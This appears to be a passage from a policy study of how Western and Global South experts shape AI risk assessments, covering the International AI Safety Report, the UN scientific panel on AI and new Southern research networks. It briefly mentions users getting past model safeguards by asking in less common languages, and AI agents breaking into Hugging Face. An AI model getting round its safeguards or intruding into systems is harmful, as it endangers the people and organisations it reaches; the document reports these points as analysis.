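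This complicates Orembo's distinction. The model makes the mistake because it learned too little Tigrinya, but the mistake becomes dangerous because the hospital has no one to check the note. She would probably agree, since she describes risk as a relationship between systems, institutions and societies. Still, the example means deployment harms are partly a problem for laboratories, which cannot leave them all to local regulators.

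If the mother never complains, the developer never hears of the mistake and the next patient gets the same one.

### What the Report dropped

The Report would be the natural place to survey evidence on such failures, but its 2026 edition does so only in part. Its section on reliability covers systems that invent facts or give misleading advice, and the Report also mentions that models do worse in languages less common in their training data. Medical translation therefore falls within its scope, but several other deployment harms do not.

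Bengio and his colleagues explain in a footnote that the 2026 edition is narrower than the January 2025 edition, "which also addressed issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright". The earlier edition also had sections on the global divide in AI research and on market concentration, both of obvious interest to poorer countries, but the 2026 edition has no section on either. Orembo's example of credit-scoring software would have belonged mainly under bias, and the identity scheme under privacy.

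Eight risks, not all of them speculative, kept their own sections. Four concern deliberate misuse: crime using AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Two concern malfunctions, which are unreliability and loss of control. The last two are effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions.

Bengio's foreword gives two reasons for narrowing the Report. Uncertainty is high at the frontier of AI capabilities, so careful analysis is especially valuable there, and a narrower Report would complement the UN panel.

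The argument from uncertainty could equally have led him to the opposite conclusion. Bias in American software is fairly well documented, but very few people have studied what happens when a clinic in Tigray or Malawi relies on a chatbot. The UN panel has since found that evidence on AI's impacts comes mostly from rich, English-speaking settings. If the Report should focus on the least understood risks, harms from using AI in poor countries qualify as well as loss of control does. A better defence of his position is that some frontier harms could be severe and irreversible, so governments cannot wait for evidence to accumulate.

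The second reason had a timing problem, because the UN panel did not yet exist when Bengio planned the edition. For about five months after the new Report came out, neither the Report nor the panel offered a current assessment of bias, privacy or environmental damage. Bengio now co-chairs the UN panel, so he has not abandoned these subjects for good.

The Bletchley Declaration stressed frontier AI but also mentioned human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, so it did not force the Report to narrow its scope either. Two years later, the Report covered less of that list, while more African and Asian organisations were reviewing drafts. Bengio did not identify the people he consulted, so it is unclear how much support the narrower scope had among non-Western nominees.

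### Two ministers introduce the same document

Two government ministers also wrote forewords to the 2026 edition. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, hoped that a shared understanding would build trust and encourage people to adopt AI, but he named no risks. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister, was more specific, but his description of the Report does not quite match its text.

Vaishnaw wrote that the edition reviewed wider impacts on "labour markets, human autonomy and concentration of power". Only the first two have their own sections. He may have meant remarks elsewhere in the text, or his office may have used an earlier outline.

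He also called responsible openness of AI models essential for India and the Global South. Bengio and his colleagues acknowledge that open-weight models help people with fewer resources, but emphasise the dangers of releasing them.

The gap is wider on computing power. Vaishnaw wanted fair access to it, while Bengio and his colleagues mostly discuss it as a factor that makes models more capable and expensive. They do not recommend policies, so they could not have endorsed his demand, but they could have examined whether unequal access is itself a safety problem. A government without enough computing power or expertise cannot test the foreign models that its hospitals use, and must trust tests done elsewhere.

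### Looking for the reviewers' hand

The drafts and reviewers' comments are not public, so outsiders cannot show that any passage in the Report was added because a non-Western reviewer asked for it. A few passages might have originated that way. The 2026 edition estimates that fewer than 10% of people use AI in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Its introduction warns that risks "may manifest differently across countries and regions" because of differences in adoption, infrastructure and institutions. The Report's remark about less common languages might have come from Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan company that works on Kinyarwanda and reviewed the draft. But all three passages are brief, and any well-informed Western writer could have added them.

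Chinese influence on the content is easier to trace because Kwan Yee Ng was one of the writers. The Chinese material broadened the evidence about managing frontier risks but did not add a new kind of risk.

The Dialogues and the Singapore Consensus show a similar pattern. Chinese scientists helped found the Dialogues, so the agenda was partly theirs from the start, but the main demands in all five statements concern dangerous capabilities or loss of control. The second edition of the Singapore Consensus added societal resilience, but it attributes this to the past year's incidents, not to newcomers such as India's electronics ministry.

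### Frontier risks in poorer countries

Defenders of the agenda can point out that a dangerous model would also harm countries that had no part in building it. Ee and Kraprayoon (2025) make this case in *AI safety needs Southeast Asia’s expertise and engagement*, using the example of the scam industry in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos. By one UN estimate, hundreds of thousands of people work in its centres, many of them trafficked there. Americans alone lost an estimated $3.5 billion to these networks in 2023. Chatbots and cloned voices let each scammer deceive more people at once, while many governments in the region have few resources for cybersecurity.

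Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon wrote when AI agents were much weaker. In a test they cite, agents completed a whole scam only 36% of the time. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, a company with far more technical expertise than most public hospitals. The break-in makes it harder to dismiss the danger that frontier models pose to poorly defended countries as a Western preoccupation.

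They also want frontier research to change. They argue that tests of whether a model helps criminals should reflect how real gangs work, which local experts know best. A researcher might measure whether AI helps a novice write malicious code, even though a scam centre is limited by how many people it can employ to chat in good English. A model that writes the messages would remove that limit without any hacking.

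Users can sometimes get round a model's safeguards by asking in a less common language, so criminals anywhere can exploit a weakness in Thai or Khmer. Developers in the region have built Typhoon2-Safety, a filter for harmful Thai text. A team that collected good Tigrinya data for the hospital could help another team check whether a model refuses dangerous requests in Tigrinya. Both agendas need this language work, and frontier developers have a selfish reason to pay for it.

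But this reply shows only that poorer countries should care about frontier risks. It is not a reason to leave out credit scoring or welfare software, and Ee and Kraprayoon do not claim it is.

### Leaving the rest to others

A second defence is that no single document can cover everything. Specialised surveys are often better, and the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers bias, privacy and environmental damage, which Bengio had dropped, as well as loss of control.

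Researchers are also organising outside the three efforts. According to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, the new Global South Network for Trustworthy AI brings together institutions from Asia, Africa and Latin America to study how AI works in local languages and conditions. At the launch, organisations promised to contribute to multilingual tests and incident-reporting tools, but company representatives warned that covering thousands of languages and millions of cultural settings would be hard.

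Dividing the work is sensible if both halves get money and attention, but so far they have not had equal shares. The British institute is well funded and tests models before release through voluntary agreements with developers. Orembo notes that few countries in the Global South belong to the network of such institutes. She proposes a regional institute under the African Union, because 54 separate ones would be unrealistic. Until something like it exists, the organisations left to deal with deployment harms will often be unable to examine the models.

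Dividing the risks by region also makes them look more geographical than they are. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) points out that many of the harms AI threatens to cause in Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia come from inequality, and may also be common among marginalised people in Europe and North America. A welfare claimant in Rotterdam can have as little power to contest an automated decision as one in Nairobi. More seats for African governments would not necessarily help either claimant, since governments often use such software themselves.

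### Who is afraid of what?

The third defence is that many non-Western scientists chose the frontier agenda themselves. Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi have both warned of human extinction, and they did not need Western colleagues to persuade them of the danger. But their views are weak evidence of non-Western opinion in general, because holding those views helped bring them into these circles. Chege's view is stronger evidence, because Brookings invited her to take part in a series meant to challenge Western assumptions and she still defined AI safety in terms of frontier systems.

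Surveys give only a partial picture of which risks experts in the Global South would put first. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged that the most severe harms over the next five years would come from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. The ranking broadly supports the frontier agenda, but it combines all the experts' answers, so it does not show whether those in Africa or Latin America would agree. One of the listed risks, the centralisation of power, is close to the subject that Vaishnaw mentioned and that the Report has no section on.

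Consultations in South-East Asia suggest more interest in adoption. *Malaysia's role in AI safety in Southeast Asia*, by the Malaysian research institute KRI, lists being left behind on AI as the first of three concerns and unsafe AI as the second, although the order may not be a ranking. AI Safety Asia held six round tables on policy in 11 countries for Brookings' *AI Safety Governance, The Southeast Asian Way*, which describes the region's approach as pragmatic, combining safety with development.

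Members of the public may worry even less. In a 2026 survey of 1,864 people aged 18 to 35 in ten African and South Asian countries, nearly 80% expected AI to improve education and learning. Many emphasized its opportunities more than the job losses and misinformation that dominate debate in richer countries, according to an article by the researchers in the South African magazine Stuff. Young adults are not experts on AI risk, and people who have barely used a technology may underestimate its dangers. Still, the answers do not fit either side of Orembo's distinction very well, because for many of these people the harm to avoid may be having no useful AI at all.

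Bengio could learn more by asking the members of his advisory panel to rank, in one list, the eight risks he kept and the four named in the footnote. Most members are officials, so their answers would partly reflect their ministries' priorities. But publishing the answers by country would at least show whether the nominees from Kenya, India and Brazil wanted the narrower Report they were asked to review.

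## Do other ways of choosing experts include more of the world?

More than half the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI come from outside the West, and the members write the panel's reports themselves. Anyone with the right expertise could apply for a seat. Research organisations in Asia, Africa and Latin America have also widened participation by forming their own network, governments by linking their AI safety institutes, and China by starting several bodies that it leads.

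### How the UN chose 40 people

The rules are in the UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted by consensus on 26 August. Members serve three-year terms as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. They must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and UN employees cannot join. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They write one report a year, which may inform policy but not prescribe it, and can add shorter briefs on particular subjects. Their remit excludes military AI.

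Under the final text, no more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The United Nations (2025) draft of June limited only shared nationality, while the United Nations (2025) draft of July limited only shared employers. The June draft also required the Secretary-General to give "due consideration" to government nominees. That phrase was removed in July and restored in the final text.

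These changes came out of an argument about how much say governments should have. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted more involvement in nominating experts, while the Global North opposed any channel for government influence. Both positions make sense, because a country without a famous AI laboratory can always nominate someone, but its researchers may lose an open competition to people with more publications.

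Governments also have different priorities from other groups. The UN received over 1,500 written submissions before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in these submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. If governments had chosen the panel, its members might have cared more about computing power and training and less about dangerous models.

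People applied for themselves through an open call. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, it ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries. About one applicant in 65 got a seat. The Associated Press reports that the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's technology office reviewed the candidates. The Secretary-General then sent the Assembly a single list of 40 names.

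The UN General Assembly approved the AI panel on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the United States and Paraguay voted against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote. The American representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the selection had not been transparent.

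The complaint about transparency has some merit, because states had to accept or reject the list as a whole. Ukraine objected to one person, Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at the Russian state-owned bank Sberbank, and abstained on the whole list of 40. The fear of authoritarian influence is harder to support, because China has two members, Russia one and Iran one, and the panel has no power to regulate. The Iranian member, Hoda Heidari, teaches at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh.

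China, one of the two countries that develop nearly all the leading models, voted in favour and asked the panel to make capacity-building a "core issue". American hostility matters less to a survey of published research than it would to a treaty, and the International AI Safety Report also came out without American backing. A White House adviser did speak at the Geneva meeting where the panel presented its findings. But the panel has no power to obtain test results that American companies keep private.

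### Where the members come from

The table sorts the members into the UN's regional groups by nationality, based on the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*. The "Western Europe and others" group includes the United States, Canada, Australia, Israel and Türkiye.

| Regional group | Members | Of whom at a university in Western Europe, the United States or Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 4 |
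| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 2 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 1 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 1 |
| Western Europe and others | 15 | not counted |

Even here, the Western group is overrepresented, with fewer than 30 of the UN's 193 member states but 15 of the 40 seats. Half of the African members work on other continents: Rita Orji of Nigeria in Canada, Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal at Princeton, Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt in Zurich, and Tegawendé Bissyandé of Burkina Faso in Luxembourg, though he also co-founded an AI centre at home. Dieng probably understands Senegal far better than her American colleagues do, but she does not have to work within a Senegalese university's budget.

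The nationality cap allows only two US nationals, but eight members have posts at US universities. Princeton and ETH Zurich have two members each, the most that the rules allow. Without the cap on members per employer, more seats might have gone to foreign staff at the same few universities.

Around 18 of the 40 experts work at institutions outside the West, by the definition used for the International AI Safety Report's panel, though a few are hard to classify. The IPCC took decades to reach about the same share. Only one of the 33 writers of the Report's 2026 edition worked outside the West.

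The UN panel also admitted company employees, whereas companies only reviewed drafts of the Report. Joëlle Barral works at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel at Meta and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce. Ethiopia's member, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, so a seat that represents Africa is also held by an employee of an American company. Company employees know things about frontier models that professors do not, but they also have an interest in the panel's conclusions.

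Of the 41 people with a role in at least two of the earlier efforts, only Yoshua Bengio sits on the UN panel. Its two Chinese members, Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba Cloud, and Song Haitao, who leads an AI institute in Shanghai, are not among the 12 Chinese regulars. At least two other panel members had roles in the Report: Teresa Ludermir of Brazil as a senior adviser, and Balaraman Ravindran as India's nominee. The open call evidently reached well beyond the people usually invited.

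Bengio now has a leading role in a fourth body, the UN panel. The British government made him Chair of the Report, whereas the panel's members elected him at their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, along with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Most of the people who could vote were not from the West, so it is harder to call him a Western choice for this role.

### Three months' work

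The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July. According to the United Nations, the members prepared it in three months, holding over 60 online meetings and one three-day meeting in person. Twelve UN staff helped, three as editors and nine as rapporteurs. The editors answered to the panel on content, and the UN cannot review or change the findings.

Much of the text is about how few people decide what AI becomes. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The United States also had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. The panel argues that a country with access to AI can still have little control over it if it depends on foreign models that it cannot inspect or adapt.

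The panel also found that the same technology can have different effects in different places. Employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI fell by about 15% relative to other workers, but studies in Denmark found almost no effect. In India, AI helped screen over 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The screening saved patients' sight because an existing care network made sure they got treatment. Orembo argued that a safe model can do harm where institutions are weak. These cases suggest that institutions also determine how much good a model does.

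On safety, the panel warned that models give dangerous answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. A filter might recognise a scam in English but miss one that uses local languages and East African mobile money. This is both a frontier problem and a deployment problem, and the panel gives it much more space than most documents from the earlier efforts do.

Some of the members' influence is easy to trace, unlike that of the nominees who commented on the Report. The passages on language cite work co-written by two members. Tuka Alhanai of the United Arab Emirates studied African languages, and Anna Korhonen of Finland studied which languages AI leaves behind. Members also cited their own work on other subjects, as the drafters did in Singapore.

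Experts at a private discussion in July noticed that the panel's document and the 2026 edition of the Report identified many of the same risks, according to a summary by Tanner and colleagues that doesn't name the speakers. This overlap is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the panel used the Report as a source and Bengio chaired both groups.

Both leave out military AI. Because the panel is not allowed to cover it, the panel could not examine the lethal autonomous weapons that worried Podar and her co-signatories.

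### How people received it

Responses tended to reflect what each reader already cared about. Fudan University in Shanghai praised experts from different countries for reaching so much agreement so quickly. *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*, in the Indian Express, gave a section to the divide in computing power, a sensitive issue in India, which is buying hardware to catch up. The Manushya Foundation, a human-rights group, thought the panel's data supported a harsher conclusion and wanted the panel to name the ownership and business model of big technology companies as its central finding.

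The most detailed criticism came from five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions of their donations. Members must disclose their interests to the UN, but the report does not include their declarations, so readers cannot see, for instance, what shares the company employees on the panel hold. Virginia Dignum had supported creating the panel, as a member of the UN advisory body that proposed it.

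Tucker and colleagues also object that the UN panel's members reported a "broad consensus" when their job was to document disagreements as well. In February, the British representative had asked members to agree on how to manage differences of opinion and to publish the procedure. Five months later, Tucker and colleagues were still asking for one. Ciarán Seoighe got a page for his objections to the interim version of the International AI Safety Report, but a UN panel member who thought the panel's text too pessimistic, or not pessimistic enough, has no such page.

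Tucker and colleagues' complaint that catastrophic risk crowds out existing harms is less convincing. Only two of the eight headings in the panel's main evidence, the speed of progress and AI agents, are mostly about frontier systems. The others include uneven access, shared facts and human rights. But they are right that the panel does not explain how it ranked its subjects. In July it listed the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance as subjects for future briefs, but its first brief, in September, was about the Hugging Face breach. Few people would have wanted the panel to ignore the breach, but environmental damage is gradual, so it is easy to keep postponing.

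The panel accepted some loss of scrutiny so that it could publish sooner. Its members describe the preliminary text as a basis for wider consultation with outside experts, whereas hundreds of outsiders comment on an IPCC draft before publication. The members can make up for this in the fuller report due in 2027. The General Assembly, where the United States has one vote like every other member, may also reconsider the panel's terms that year.

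### Southern organisations on their own

The founders of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI launched it at the Delhi summit on 20 February 2026, without waiting for governments to invite them. Urvashi Aneja, who runs the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, said that many countries in the Global South were unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon, and that local organisations could find problems that laboratory tests miss. According to Digital Watch, the other founders are the responsible-AI centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Global Center for AI Governance, ITS Rio in Brazil and the International Innovation Corps.

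Aneja announced five projects to launch within a year:

- tests of how well models work in different languages
- a classification of gender-related harms, for use in reporting incidents
- guidelines for governments that buy AI systems
- better methods of evaluation, including for effects on jobs
- a study of whether AI tools give doctors and other health workers what they need

None of them is about weapons or loss of control. The founders could choose deployment harms because they were not joining somebody else's agenda.

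Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation described the kind of error they might find. In some African languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water", so a chatbot could miss the start of labour. Chenai Chair, who directs a centre for African languages, worried about a farming assistant that speaks in a man's voice. She said the voice could lead to violence in the home where men and women are very unequal. A translation test would not detect this problem, because every word could be correct.

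The guidelines for buyers may be the most useful project. A health ministry cannot make a foreign company redesign its model, but it can refuse to buy the model until the company shows test results in the languages patients speak. At the summit, leading companies also promised to share data on how people use their models and to develop multilingual tests. Abhishek Singh of the Indian government hoped the network would help ensure that they kept these promises. The promises are voluntary, though, and another speaker, Amir Banifatemi of the IT company Cognizant, said that "there is no penalty of not being safe".

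Local knowledge is slow and expensive to collect. Chair's organisation works on 50 of Africa's more than 2,000 documented languages. Testers also have to repeat their work because developers keep changing their models. Microsoft promised to invest in infrastructure and share some of its data. This would help, but the network would then rely on a company whose products it should examine.

The network is close to hospitals and farms, but it has no official right to see a model before release. It also lacks the backing of the American and Chinese governments, though this matters less for testing products that anyone can buy. Ravindran, whose centre is a founder, was more concerned about the number of new networks, since others were starting in Africa, in China and through the UN, and he wanted them to coordinate. He knows the problem first-hand because he also sits on the UN panel and was India's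 nominee for the Report. Quintin Chou-Lambert, a member of the UN panel's secretariat, also spoke at the launch.

### The safety institutes

The international network of AI safety institutes is much narrower, but some of its members can test models that nobody else outside the companies has seen. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU launched it in November 2024. China, India and Brazil were not among the founders. In Delhi, Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, said that his country was the only member from the Global South and that "the global north of artificial intelligence is two countries and a few companies". By that description, most of the rich members are outsiders too.

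The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Tanner and colleagues. The UN panel has to rely mostly on what others publish. But the institute's own position is uncertain. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access before release. He put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gave the standards agency that houses the institute only a consultative role. Security agencies are less likely than scientists to share what they learn with Kenya.

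This network overlaps most with the Singapore Consensus, to which several of the institutes sent staff in 2025. Kwok-Yan Lam, the director of Singapore's institute, has also signed a Dialogue statement. The UN panel suggests that other countries could benefit by sending regulators on temporary postings to technical bodies. An official who spent six months at the British institute would probably learn more about testing than one who commented on several drafts of the Report.

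### Chinese-led bodies

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries agreed to found in Shanghai in July 2026, admits states, not individual experts. Speakers at the July discussion noted that no Western country and few African ones had signed, and thought the organization was more about appearances than commitments. They spoke within a week of the signing, before it could have achieved much, and at a forum run from Washington, which is not the most sympathetic audience. Some also thought China's diplomacy had done less for poorer countries than its release of open models, which a university in Lagos can download whatever agreements its government signs.

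The organisation has the firm support of one frontier power, and it offers the help with building capacity that governments told the UN they wanted most. But it lacks American and European support and has no obvious role for independent scientists.

The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which deals with supplies of chips and minerals and had 24 signatories by late June. Participants in the discussion worried that the two organisations would divide the world into camps. Smaller countries do not seem to see it that way. Costa Rica, which together with Spain led the negotiations on the UN resolution, and El Salvador, which co-chaired the Geneva meeting, both joined Pax Silica in June.

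Experts have a larger role in the International Research Network on AI Development and Governance, or AIR Net. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge launched it in 2025 under an alliance of scientific organisations from countries in China's Belt and Road programme. In AIR Net's founding statement, *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025), they ask researchers to warn of ethical risks, advise governments and listen to the public. They propose no red lines, thresholds or inspections, so the statement is far milder than those they signed at the Dialogues.

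Five of the 41 regulars belong to AIR Net, including its two chairs along with Xue Lan, Lu Chaochao and Xu Wei. Sumaya Nur Adan, who argued for including the Global South, is also a member. The member list describes her as "originally Kenya", and she is the only African on it. Edson Prestes is the only expert member at a Latin American university. Of the 30 expert members, 22 work at institutions in mainland China or Hong Kong, most of them in Beijing.
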